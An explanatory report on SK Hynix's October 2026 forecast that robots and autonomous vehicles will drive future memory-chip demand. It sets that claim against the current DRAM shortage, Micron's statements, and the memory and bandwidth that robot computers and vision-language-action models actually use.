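# Robots as the next driver of memory demand: SK Hynix's October 2026 forecast

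## Memory chips, the 2026 shortage and where robots come in

Memory chips hold the data and programs that a processor works on. In 2026 they are scarce and expensive, mostly because AI data centers are buying so many of them. Memory chipmakers have begun to name self-driving vehicles and robots as the next large source of demand.

### Types of memory

Phones, servers and robots all use two basic kinds of memory. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is fast working memory that holds whatever the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so device makers use it for storage, as in a laptop's solid-state drive. It is slower than DRAM, and its cells wear out after a limited number of writes. When someone opens an app on a phone, the phone copies it from NAND into DRAM, and an AI model has to be copied the same way before it can run.

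DRAM comes in several forms. They use much the same memory cells but differ in packaging, power use and how quickly data can move in and out.

- DDR5 is the ordinary kind, found in PCs and servers.
- LPDDR is low-power DRAM. Chipmakers developed it for phones, and it now also goes into cars, robots and some AI servers.
- HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical connections running through the silicon. It sits right beside the AI processor in a data center. It is very fast and costly to make.

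A robot's designer has to pay for both memory capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how much data a memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Bandwidth is how much data moves between memory and processor each second, in gigabytes per second. Suppose an AI model takes up 10 GB and the processor has to read all of it for each step of output. The device needs at least 10 GB of free DRAM to hold the model. If the memory delivers 100 GB per second, the processor can read the model at most ten times a second, however fast the processor is. Doubling only the capacity would make room for a 20 GB model, but that model would run at half the speed.

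Chipmakers can trade bandwidth for capacity. In a speech that 권 (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24, in *안현 SK하이닉스 사장 "3D 적층 D램·HBF로 AI 메모리 병목 해결"*, SK Hynix's head of development, Ahn Hyun, described a planned product called high-bandwidth flash, which would stack NAND chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. The company is aiming for about half the bandwidth of HBM of the same generation and about ten times the capacity. Ahn argued that NAND's slow writing and limited endurance matter less here because running a finished AI model involves far more reading than writing.

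### Who makes it, and how much

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix took 37.8% and 28.7% of DRAM revenue, and Micron, of the United States, took 20.6%. These figures are from the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of the rest went to the Chinese maker CXMT. Total DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion, up 24.5% from the previous quarter.

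Very little of this growth came from making more memory. A second research firm, Counterpoint, found that DRAM revenue was nearly five times its level of a year earlier, while shipments, counted in bits, grew by only about 4%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per GB. At that price, the quarter's revenue of nearly $200 billion corresponds to about 13 billion GB of DRAM. Market researchers usually count in terabits (Tbit) of 125 GB each, which puts the quarter's shipments at a little over 100 million Tbit. Any new source of demand has to be compared with that total.

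SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter was 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion), more than four times that of a year earlier, and 80% of it was operating profit, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Margins this high are unusual for a manufacturer, but they are what one would expect when customers are competing for a product whose supply can't grow quickly.

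### How the shortage works

The buying starts in AI data centers. Nam reports that SK Hynix attributed the quarter's DRAM growth to HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and to sharply higher server memory sales. The company also sold more NAND as storage drives for data centers.

Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the shortages across other industries to demand for HBM. Counterpoint's figures complicate this a little, because HBM's share of the market fell over the year. HBM revenue almost doubled, but revenue from ordinary DDR memory rose by 500% and from LPDDR by nearly 400%. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software and need many more general-purpose processors (CPUs) alongside the specialized AI processors (GPUs). Cloud AI systems used to have four GPUs for each CPU. The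 ratio is now about two to one and heading toward one to one, according to an estimate relayed by 凤凰网. Each CPU also comes with more DRAM. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have 1.5 terabytes (1,500 GB) per CPU socket, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

The cloud companies can also afford to keep buying. Those in North America had already signed multi-year supply agreements when they ordered still more server modules in the third quarter, and TrendForce names these extra orders as the main reason that contract prices rose. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure may be too high. TrendForce also expects total capital spending to grow by 50% that year, and the two forecasts together imply that spending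 on everything other than memory (processors, buildings, power equipment) would fall by about a tenth, which is hard to reconcile with a building boom.

HBM worsens the shortage because it takes more silicon to make. Memory makers cut their chips from silicon wafers, and a factory can process only a limited number each month. HBM needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same amount of memory, Micron warned in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference, and the gap is growing with each generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Some of the area goes to the vertical connections and the circuits that move data, and a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. If a company making only DDR5 moved a tenth of its wafers to HBM, it would lose a tenth of its DDR5 output and gain only about a third of that amount in HBM. Its total output in gigabytes would drop by nearly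 7%.

A chart in Voronoi's *AI memory fills 22% of the factory space but makes only 9%* (2026), based on TrendForce figures from June, provides a rough check on that ratio. If "AI memory" here means HBM, the shares in the title imply that HBM takes about 2.9 times as much factory space per gigabyte as other memory. The chart is second-hand and weak evidence on its own, but the result is close to Micron's number.

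High prices are bringing new supply, but slowly. SK Hynix attributes the lag to increasingly difficult manufacturing processes and the long time it takes to build new plants, according to its results release, carried in Chinese in 杨 (2026), *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new factories to start production until 2028. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's managers told analysts more factories would not bring a proportional increase in memory, because products like HBM use more production resources and finer circuits now add less output than they used to. It also reports their statement that customers want more than twice as much as the company can currently supply. The company had a reason to make the first claim, since it was responding to worries about a future glut. Buyers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, so the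 second claim is better evidence of current scarcity than of what customers will eventually use.

### Who goes short

The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, and other buyers have to pay more for what is left (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects phone makers to ship 14% fewer phones in 2026 than the 1.27 billion they shipped in 2025, and PC makers to ship 13.9% fewer PCs. It expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more. Cheap phones are affected most because memory is a larger share of their build cost. IDC forecasts about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

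The annual figures are partly forecasts, but the fall already appears in the quarterly data. Phone shipments dropped by 22% in the third quarter, to 255.3 million. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this record fall to memory costs.

In the quarter Micron reported at the end of September, the unit that sells memory for phones and PCs was the only one to ship less than before. It also had the company's highest operating margin, at 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The margin of the unit that serves carmakers and builders of industrial and other embedded devices rose from 20% to 79% in a year. Makers of vehicles and robots are therefore already paying shortage prices, whether or not their demand grows later.

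IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, but SK Hynix says it will probably last through 2030. Price rises are already slowing, and TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to go up by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, partly because PC and phone makers are close to the limit of what they can absorb, Evertiq reports. SK Hynix's shares jumped nearly 11% on the day of its results but were still at about half of their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Howell says overcapacity could follow. A factory that a memory maker plans during a shortage may open after the shortage ends, which gives the company an obvious interest in finding the next big customer.

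### Physical AI and the memory inside a robot

"Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, chiefly self-driving vehicles and robots, including humanoids. Tens of millions of cars are already sold each year, while humanoid robots are not yet a mass market. A chipmaker's forecast about physical AI could therefore come true through vehicles alone, even if robots remained a minor source of memory demand.

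A robot uses memory much as a phone or PC does, but it takes in more data. 권 (2026), in *로봇용 D램 수요 4년 새 20배…삼성·SK, 새 시장 공략*, describes humanoids that take in data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and touch sensors, and have to work out their next movement in real time. DRAM holds the AI model and the data it is working on. NAND stores the software and data that the robot must keep when it is switched off. More developers are using "end-to-end" models, which go from images and sound to action in one system, and more are adding "world models", which predict how the surroundings will change. Both make the onboard AI more complex, so it generally needs more DRAM to run and more NAND to store.

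Designers of humanoids mostly choose LPDDR over HBM for the DRAM, mainly to conserve the battery. It powers both the motors and the computer, so any power used by memory shortens the robot's working time. HBM also needs elaborate packaging next to a large processor, and cooling to match. Data centers can justify HBM because one processor serves many users at once and rarely sits idle, whereas a robot's computer runs only one body. The robot still needs bandwidth, because reading the model slowly from memory delays its reactions, but its power and cost budgets are much smaller.

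This puts robot makers in a different part of the memory market from HBM, the product SK Hynix is known for in AI. Developers train robots' AI models on data-center machines with large amounts of HBM, but that demand looks like any other data-center demand. The robots themselves add demand for LPDDR and NAND. Phone makers buy the same kinds of memory and are currently short of them, and AI servers have begun to use LPDDR as well. These chips also compete for factory space with everything else a memory maker could produce. A robot maker that wants more memory in 2026 is bidding against much larger customers.

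In its release of 28 October 2026, SK Hynix forecast that AI for businesses and consumers would lead memory demand in the short term, and that physical AI, such as autonomous driving and robots, would drive it in the medium to long term. Could robots add significantly to demand in a market where about 13 billion GB of DRAM is shipped in a quarter, and if so, when?

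## What SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung have said

SK Hynix's forecast about robots takes up one sentence of a quarterly results release. Micron has said more, and most press reports repeat its figure of about 200 GB of DRAM per robot. Neither company said in these statements how many robots it expects.

### SK Hynix's statement of 28 October 2026

杨 reproduced the release in Chinese. In it, SK Hynix forecast that the market would keep growing, with business and consumer AI first and physical AI following in the medium to long term. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'. Memory crisis could last until 2030* gives the English wording for the latter as "physical AI such as autonomous driving and robotics". In a separate paragraph of the release, the company says it expects supply to fall short of demand through 2030.

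The sentence has no numbers in it. SK Hynix did not say how many robots it expects manufacturers to build, how many gigabytes each would need, what share of memory demand robots would account for, or when they would start to matter. Without the first two figures, nobody can calculate how much memory robots would need and compare it with the roughly 13 billion GB of DRAM that the industry ships in a quarter.

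SK Hynix was much more specific about data centers. In its release, the company said that AI raises productivity in software development, customer service and search, which leads to more use of AI and therefore more spending on infrastructure. It added that this spending had spread from a handful of companies to ordinary businesses and national governments. On the analysts' call the same day, the chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said, citing market researchers, that the big cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60% in 2027 and that the power capacity approved for them would more than double. Kim expected the market for AI data-center infrastructure to grow by about 40% a year until 2030. For memory as a whole, Kim forecast that DRAM demand would grow by around 25% in 2027 and NAND demand by somewhat under 20%, after allowing for how much chipmakers can supply.

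Kim gave physical AI half a sentence on that call, saying in the transcript 董 published that it was expected to broaden the range of demand further in the medium to long term. This is a weaker claim than the one in the release, since a new group of customers can broaden a market while remaining a small part of it. The difference may not mean much, because the transcript relies on an interpreter and an AI-assisted translation. But Kim's other figures also support the weaker claim. A market growing by 40% a year nearly quadruples in four years, so on SK Hynix's own outlook data centers would still be growing fast in 2030, from a far bigger base. Kim also expected shipments of PCs and mobile devices to fall, and counted on AI infrastructure to make up for the loss.

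Two reports by journalists who cover the company closely do not mention robots. Nam, writing for an English-language paper in Seoul, covered the 2030 shortage, the data-center outlook, the new HBM generation and the dividends. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026), a Korean summary of the call, deals mostly with contracts, HBM production and payments to shareholders.

### Does "medium to long term" mean after 2030?

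According to TechRadar's headline, SK Hynix predicted that the shortage could last until 2030 and that robots would eat up memory "after that". The release does not support this order. Its forecast about who will buy memory gives no dates, and its forecast about supply gives one date. The headline combined the two forecasts, while Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) kept them separate and put physical AI "in the longer term".

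The timing of robot makers' orders matters to anyone who has to buy memory. If robot makers start ordering large amounts before 2030, they will add to an existing shortage and push prices up further. If the orders come later, they could instead help to fill the factories that chipmakers are now building, which might otherwise produce too much.

A statement by chief executive Kwak Noh-jung, quoted by Evertiq, may indicate what SK Hynix means by the phrase. He said that long-term contracts were giving the company "mid-to-long term demand visibility". Those contracts typically run for five years. If Kwak and the release use the term in the same way, the medium term covers at least part of the period before 2031, and physical AI could begin to matter during the shortage. This inference rests on one phrase in a corporate statement, though, and SK Hynix may not have had a particular year in mind.

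### Micron's statements from June to September

On Micron's June 2026 earnings call, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that a humanoid robot carries ten times as much memory as an average "L2+" vehicle, which can steer, brake and accelerate itself while a human driver supervises. He said Micron expected robots to cause a large rise in memory demand, starting in the late 2020s and lasting for decades.

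In June, Mehrotra gave only multiples, not gigabytes, and without a clear baseline. Earlier in the same passage, Mehrotra said that vehicles at L2+ and above have over five times the memory and storage of an average vehicle, and that they would make up more than 20% of vehicles this year. If a fifth of vehicles each had five times the average for all vehicles, they would account for all the memory and storage, leaving none for the rest. By "an average vehicle" Mehrotra presumably meant an older or less automated one. The tenfold figure for humanoids may still be right, but the unclear baseline suggests treating it as a round number for investors.

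Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* (2026) gave a firmer timeline than Mehrotra had, describing Micron as expecting humanoids to move to mass deployment in a five-year period around 2030. Mehrotra had spoken of when a cycle of demand would begin, which could be well before robots are common. Gasgoo also offered an explanation for the tenfold gap, which Mehrotra had not broken down. A humanoid takes in data from hundreds of sensors for vision, touch, force and posture. It has to run a large vision-language-action model (an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements) on board, because sending data to the cloud and back would take too long for fine movements. It also works in homes and warehouses, which are less orderly than roads. These are reasons to expect a humanoid to need more memory than a car with driver assistance, but they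 don't show why it would need ten times as much. Gasgoo warned that robots were still expensive, that their AI was immature and that shipments were small, so the extra memory demand was for now a matter of "strategic positioning".

TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) reports that Mehrotra, in an August interview with CNBC, named autonomous vehicles as the first major use of physical AI, with robots and AI-enabled consumer devices adding to demand in the years ahead. This is more informative than SK Hynix's sentence, which mentions vehicles and robots together without giving an order.

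The 200 GB figure came with Micron's results of 30 September, but two articles report it differently. According to TechSpot, Mehrotra said that each humanoid would need at least around 200 GB of DRAM and several terabytes of storage. TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?* took the figure from the guidance that accompanied the results and applied it to each unit of "physical AI" towards the end of the decade. Both articles drew on posts by investment commentators on X. Physical AI includes vehicles, so the 200 GB could refer to a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself without supervision within set conditions, with humanoids reaching a similar amount later. If so, Micron said little about how much memory robots will need in 2030.

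If the 200 GB figure describes a humanoid, Mehrotra's June multiple of ten implies that an average L2+ car has 20 GB of DRAM, assuming the multiple applied to DRAM alone and not to DRAM and storage together.

TechSpot went further and reported that Micron expects physical AI and humanoids to become bigger drivers of memory demand than AI data centers. In June, Mehrotra had said that growth from data centers would be "increasingly complemented" by phones, high-end PCs, cars, industrial equipment and robots. He may have become more confident over the summer, but it seems at least as likely that a reporter strengthened the claim.

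On Micron's timetable, demand from robots would grow years too late to make up for a collapse in data-center spending in 2027. TechSpot's headline presents robots as keeping memory prices high even if the AI bubble burst, and its article suggests that humanoids could hold demand up through 2027 and beyond. But the article also reports that Mehrotra expects demand from physical AI to accelerate only by the end of the decade. Micron's data-center revenue passed $25 billion in the June quarter. At the third quarter's average DRAM price of about $15 per GB, the 200 GB in one robot would be worth about $3,000, so Micron would have to sell the DRAM for more than eight million humanoids every three months to replace that revenue. Sales of storage for the same robots would reduce that number, but a burst bubble would lower memory prices and so raise it.

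### Samsung

There is less evidence about Samsung, the largest of the three. Some accounts say it made a statement about chips for robots in July 2026, but the wording is unconfirmed, so it should not count as a third forecast. A headline on the Korean site iNews24 said Samsung and SK Hynix were pursuing a new market in memory for robots. This suggests commercial interest, but not necessarily a prediction that the market will be large.

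### Was SK Hynix the second to say it?

A headline on the October news called SK Hynix the second big chipmaker, after Micron, to predict a wave of demand from robots. This is true only of the autumn results season, when SK Hynix reported four weeks after Micron.

SK Hynix had already brought up robots a year earlier. On its earnings call of 29 October 2025, it attributed the memory boom to companies adding AI to existing applications and to the emergence of entirely new areas such as autonomous driving and robotics, as The Korea Times reported in *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*. This was eight months before Mehrotra compared humanoids with cars, though Micron can claim to have been the first to give a number.

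The 2025 and 2026 versions also differ in timing. In October 2025 SK Hynix listed autonomous driving and robotics among the causes of a boom that was already under way. In October 2026, after a year in which its revenue more than quadrupled, it placed them in the medium to long term, behind AI for businesses and consumers. The most likely reason for the change is that demand from data centers turned out to be enough to explain the boom. The later wording is more cautious and probably more accurate.

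### How the end of the shortage moved to 2030

The date in SK Hynix's release is also fairly new. In the twelve months before the release, the company's public view of how long memory would stay scarce changed several times.

- **October 2025.** SK Hynix expected the supply of HBM to remain tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). For its other products it looked only one year ahead. In its results release SK hynix (2025) announced that it had secured demand for all its DRAM and NAND for 2026.
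- **Some time before September 2026.** The company forecast a tight supply of conventional DRAM until 2028. The source for this step is Hardware Compass' *SK hynix* (2026), from a small Hungarian site that does not date the forecast, so it is the weakest link in the sequence.
- **July 2026.** Kwak called 2027 the worst year for the shortage and expected it to last until at least 2030, as reported by Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*.
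- **August 2026.** Kwak repeated the date, this time as the end of 2030, and said there was no sign of oversupply, according to 钛媒体's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*.
- **October 2026.** The company put "through 2030" into its results release.

In October 2025 SK Hynix predicted that scarcity would last another 26 months. A year later it predicted another 50, which moved the end date from late 2027 to late 2030. The two forecasts aren't fully comparable, because the first was about HBM and the later one covers memory in general. SK Hynix also had reason to revise its forecast. Kim told analysts that demand had grown well beyond the industry's initial expectations, and the year's prices support this, so the 2025 forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

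Micron also became more pessimistic over the summer. In June, Mehrotra expected industry supply to improve gradually in 2028, but said Micron could not yet see when it would catch up with demand. After the September results, TechRadar reported that Micron had warned the shortage would get much worse in both 2027 and 2028.

These revisions bear on the robot forecast indirectly. When SK Hynix expected supply to stay tight until 2027, robots could hardly have contributed to the shortage, because so few would exist by then. Now that the shortage is expected to last until 2030, and Micron expects a cycle of robot demand to begin before the end of the decade, the two periods overlap. The overlap comes mostly from the longer shortage, as neither company has said it expects robots sooner than before.

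Kwak's remarks in August show that the company's argument for lasting demand depends little on robots. Kwak argued that memory was no longer a simple standardized commodity and that demand from AI customers remained strong. If AI spending did pass its peak, Kwak expected the next downturn to be a slow decline or a levelling off, unlike the sharp falls of past decades. The remarks, as 钛媒体 reported them, don't mention robots, although a new source of demand would have been an obvious reason to expect a gentler downturn.

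### How much weight a seller's forecast can bear

Memory makers have information that outsiders lack. Customers tell them what they plan to buy, often years ahead. SK Hynix told analysts that the volumes it was still negotiating were based on specific purchase plans that were very likely to become orders. Designers of new devices also have to test memory before they can build it in. Mehrotra said several of Micron's customers are already sampling its next generation of memory and storage, TechSpot reports.

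A chipmaker that supplies samples to a robot maker will have a good idea of how many gigabytes the next model is meant to have. It knows less about how many robots will sell, because that depends on whether they can do useful work at an acceptable price, and the chipmaker knows only what its customers hope. Robot makers tend to be optimistic about their own sales, so a supplier that adds up their plans will be optimistic too. Micron's figure for memory per robot is therefore more trustworthy than its date for the start of a multi-decade cycle.

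Both companies also gain when people believe that demand will last. Kwak's July forecast came on the day SK Hynix listed its shares on Nasdaq. By October, investors' fears of a slowdown in AI spending had halved the share price, and SK Hynix had dropped plans to list its storage subsidiary, Solidigm, because of market conditions. On the October call, managers told analysts that they considered the company's shares undervalued. MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026) reported in its headline that the outlook mattered more to investors than the results did. Another source of demand, separate from data centers, is close to an ideal answer to these investors' fears. Gasgoo made a similar point about Micron in June, writing that the company looks less dependent on any one market when it includes humanoids in its account of long-term growth.

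Buyers also hear these forecasts, and a cloud company or carmaker that expects scarcity through 2030 has more reason to sign a multi-year supply contract now and accept a high price in it.

SK Hynix's shares rose nearly 11% on results day, but this is little evidence of whether investors believed the part about robots. Operating profit was about 8% above what brokerages had forecast, by Nam's figures. Ganglani reports that Samsung also gained 9% that day, before publishing its own results, and that the main Korean index gained 6.6%, in a rally across Asian technology stocks that had begun the day before.

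SK Hynix and Micron should also not be counted as independent sources, because they sell the same products, often to the same customers, and share an interest in how the market sees the future. Their estimates of current excess demand show how imprecise such figures can be. In August Mehrotra put demand for memory at 50% above supply. In October SK Hynix said that its customers were requesting more than twice what it could provide. Both may be right, since Mehrotra's figure covers memory in general and SK Hynix's came up in a discussion of its own HBM. But customers who fear a shortage often place the same request with several suppliers, and each supplier counts it in full. Forecasts from Counterpoint and other research firms are a better check, as long as the researchers didn't get their numbers from the chipmakers.

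The risk of being proved wrong limits exaggeration to some extent. Listed companies open these calls by warning that results may differ from their predictions, and the warning protects them better when the predictions are vague. SK Hynix's sentence about physical AI would be hard to disprove by any particular date. Micron took a greater risk by naming a decade and, if the press reports are accurate, a number of gigabytes. SK Hynix also left itself room to adjust supply. 권 and 박 report that it plans to build the shells of new factories early, open their clean rooms in stages, and install equipment only as demand requires.

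Outsiders can check the amount of DRAM in a robot more easily than the companies' other claims, because makers of robots and their onboard computers publish specifications. Two hundred gigabytes is a large amount for a battery-powered machine.

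## How much memory a robot needs: evidence from hardware and models

The largest robot computer in Nvidia's datasheet for its Jetson Thor series has 128 GB of DRAM, well short of 200 GB. Most current robot models need only a fraction of that. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open vision-language-action (VLA) models on this computer in *VLA-HWBench*, and nearly all of them have less than 16 GB of weights. A robot with 200 GB would also struggle to read it all fast enough to react to what it sees.

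### What takes up the DRAM

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and they usually take up the most memory. Everything else has to fit in what remains of the single pool that the robot's CPU and GPU share.

Camera frames take up relatively little memory. Unitree offers 3-megapixel wrist cameras for its H2 Plus humanoid. At three bytes per pixel, one uncompressed frame takes 9 MB, so a second of video from three such cameras at 30 frames a second takes about 0.8 GB. Touch sensors add almost nothing. The optional hands have over 1,000 touch points per fingertip, but at two bytes per point, a reading from all ten fingers takes about 20 KB. The "hundreds of sensors" that Gasgoo cites to explain the tenfold gap between humanoids and cars therefore account for little of it, at least for DRAM.

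The model's running context can grow much larger. As a model processes images and text, it stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia's research arm, calculates how much space these results would need in a version of π0, a widely used robot model with 2.7 billion parameters. Each past moment kept in memory, with images from three cameras, adds about 13 MB. A thousand moments take 13 GB, which would cover less than two minutes if the robot stored ten a second. Ten thousand take 132 GB and would cover about 17 minutes. The standard π0 avoids this growth by working only from the current images.

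A robot's map can take up little memory. A home of 100 square metres, divided into 5 cm cubes up to a height of 2.5 metres, has two million cells, which take up 2 MB at one byte each. A map that also stores pictures or descriptions of objects would take up more.

A robot's ordinary software needs a gigabyte or more of memory. Nvidia's developer guide to saving memory gives figures for the Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer with 8 GB. Firmware and the core of the operating system reserve about 0.4 GB. The rest of the system takes 1.8 GB with a graphical desktop and 1.1 GB without one. A heavy framework for running AI models can add over 2.7 GB before it loads any weights.

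The guide's example is Reachy Mini, a small conversational robot. It runs a 2-billion-parameter model that interprets images, along with speech recognition, speech output and control software. At 16 bits per parameter, the model took 6.6 GB, although its weights come to only 4 GB, and the full set of programs did not fit in memory. After compression to 4 bits per parameter, the model took 2.2 GB of the 4.5 GB in use, so even in this simple robot about half of the memory used went to things other than the main model.

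### What goes into storage

A robot's operating system, control software and AI models don't need much NAND storage. The weights of π0.5, the successor to π0, take up about 6.5 GB. AgiBot's developer documentation page *1.3 On-board Computer* lists 512 GB of storage for the X2 Ultra humanoid, enough for nearly 80 copies of those weights.

Logs and recordings for later training need far more. Three cameras that each produce 10 megabits of compressed video per second would generate about 108 GB in an eight-hour day. Without compression, the three 3-megapixel cameras in the example above would generate 23 TB in the same time. The storage a robot needs therefore depends heavily on what its maker decides to keep. Gasgoo notes that cars with driver assistance usually save only clips of unusual events and upload them when parked.

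Some robot makers want to collect much more than clips. Figure, an American humanoid maker, gave its Figure 03 a 10-gigabit-per-second wireless link so that the fleet can upload terabytes of training data. At full speed, the link would move a terabyte in about 13 minutes, so a robot that uploads its recordings between shifts doesn't need to store weeks of them.

Micron's forecast of several terabytes of storage per humanoid is closer to what current humanoids have than its DRAM forecast is. The Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid for developers, already has 2 TB, according to Weston Robot's user guide.

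### From model size to action rate

A model's weights need memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters need 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 7 GB at 8 bits, and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. A memory of 200 GB could hold the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits or 400 billion at 4 bits.

Bandwidth sets a second limit. If the processor has to read all the weights once for every action, then:

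maximum actions per second = bandwidth ÷ (parameters × bytes per parameter)

Jetson Thor's memory delivers 273 GB per second, so the 7-billion-parameter model can produce at most 19.5 actions a second at 16 bits, and 78 at 4 bits. A model that filled all 128 GB of memory could produce about two a second, and one with 200 GB of weights could produce 1.4 at the same bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues treat ten passes a second as acceptable for a robot and 100 as high performance.

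Many models read some or all of their weights more than once per action, which lowers the limit on how often a robot can act. VLA-0, one of the models that Xu and colleagues timed, writes its movements out as numbers, one small piece of text (a token) at a time. Its 3.75 billion parameters take up 7.5 GB at 16 bits each, so reading them for each token should take at least 27 milliseconds on Thor. One call to the model produces 208 tokens, so it should take at least 5.7 seconds. Xu and colleagues measured 6.3 seconds, close to that minimum.

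π0 works differently. It reads its vision and language parts once (4.8 GB at 16 bits) and then refines a rough guess at the movements in ten steps, reading only a small action part of 0.6 GB each time. The total is 10.8 GB, which allows about 25 passes a second on Thor. Jiang and colleagues get 19 with a fuller calculation. They also checked their method against a carefully tuned program on a desktop graphics card, which reached 73–83% of the predicted speed, so these figures are ceilings.

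### Ways around the limit

Most current models produce a series of movements in one pass. π0.5 can generate 50 at a time, enough for 2.5 seconds at 20 movements a second. Longer series add little time because the processor spends most of each pass reading the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues calculate that going from 50 movements to 250 would make a pass only 11% slower on a data-center GPU. But a robot working through a long series is acting on an old image, so if a cup slips after half a second, the remaining movements are wrong.

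The robot can also compute its next movements while carrying out the previous ones. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes a model that takes 200.6 milliseconds per pass on a Jetson Orin NX, an older 16 GB computer. The previous movements take 200 milliseconds to carry out, so the robot waits only 0.6 milliseconds and still makes nearly 20 movements a second.

Another method is to run a small, fast model beside a large, slow one. Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, has a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene and the instructions 7–9 times a second. Its output guides an 80-million-parameter model that controls the upper body 200 times a second. Figure runs each model on its own embedded GPU. At 16 bits per parameter, reading the large model's weights nine times a second would take 126 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and reading the small model's 200 times a second would take 32 GB/s.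 Thor could supply enough bandwidth for both. Running the large model 200 times a second would take 2,800 GB/s, ten times what Thor has.

*LiteVLA-H* (2026) applies the same idea to drones, using a single model with two modes. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the model produces steering commands at up to 19.7 per second and longer scene descriptions at about six per second.

### What today's robots carry

The first table lists Nvidia's robot computers and each one's bandwidth limit for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (3.5 GB). The Orin figures come from an Nvidia comparison table, and those for the two newest modules come from a July 2026 Nvidia announcement.

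| Computer | DRAM | Bandwidth | Most reads per second of a 3.5 GB model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 29 | Nvidia |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 59 | Nvidia |
| Jetson T2000 (due early 2027) | 16 GB | not given | – | Nvidia |
| Jetson T3000 (due early 2027) | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | 78 | Nvidia |
| Jetson T4000 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 78 | Nvidia |
| Jetson T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 78 | Nvidia |

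Humanoid makers publish less about memory. Unitree's page for the standard H2 lists only an Intel processor for the base version, with a Thor computer as an option for developers. In its description of Helix, Figure does not say how much memory its two GPUs have.

| Humanoid | AI computer | DRAM | Storage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot X2 Ultra | Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 512 GB | AgiBot |
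| Unitree G1 EDU | Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 2 TB | Weston Robot |
| Unitree H2, base version | none | not given | not given | Unitree |
| Unitree H2 Plus | Jetson T5000 | 128 GB | not given | Unitree |

These are the computers that run the AI or that developers can program. The robots also have other computers, for example to control their motors, so their total memory is somewhat higher.

The H2 Plus has eight times as much DRAM as the G1 EDU or the X2 Ultra, but it isn't typical of a future mass-market robot. Unitree sells it for research and development, together with Nvidia's tools for collecting data and training models. Spare memory lets developers run several unfinished programs at once without compressing anything. A company that builds thousands of identical robots has a strong reason to remove memory the robots don't use.

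Nvidia is already helping customers do this. According to its July announcement, the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their memory use by up to 15 GB and moved from the 64 GB AGX Orin to a 32 GB version. Nvidia also described the T3000 there as hardware for deploying humanoids and said switching to it would reduce costs while memory prices are high. The T3000 has a quarter of the T5000's memory but the same bandwidth. Nvidia says it runs models about as fast, which is plausible for any model that fits in its memory.

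These choices show that humanoids can work with 32 GB of memory. Robot makers made them partly because of prices, however, so they don't indicate how much memory the makers would buy if it were cheap.

### Measurements on robot hardware

Xu and colleagues ran their 18 models, which have between 0.45 and 8 billion parameters, on a T5000. Each model got the same two camera images and instruction from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation, and the number of passes mattered far more. They tested one model with two ways of generating movements, which made 19 setups. Ten of these generated at least 20 movements a second, the rate at which LIBERO's robot carries them out.

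Better software and lower precision together cut π0.5's time per call from 318 milliseconds to 44. After that, memory bandwidth was the main limit on the steps that generate movements, while inefficient software still slowed the image processing. More bandwidth would therefore speed up only part of the work, and more memory capacity would not speed up any of it.

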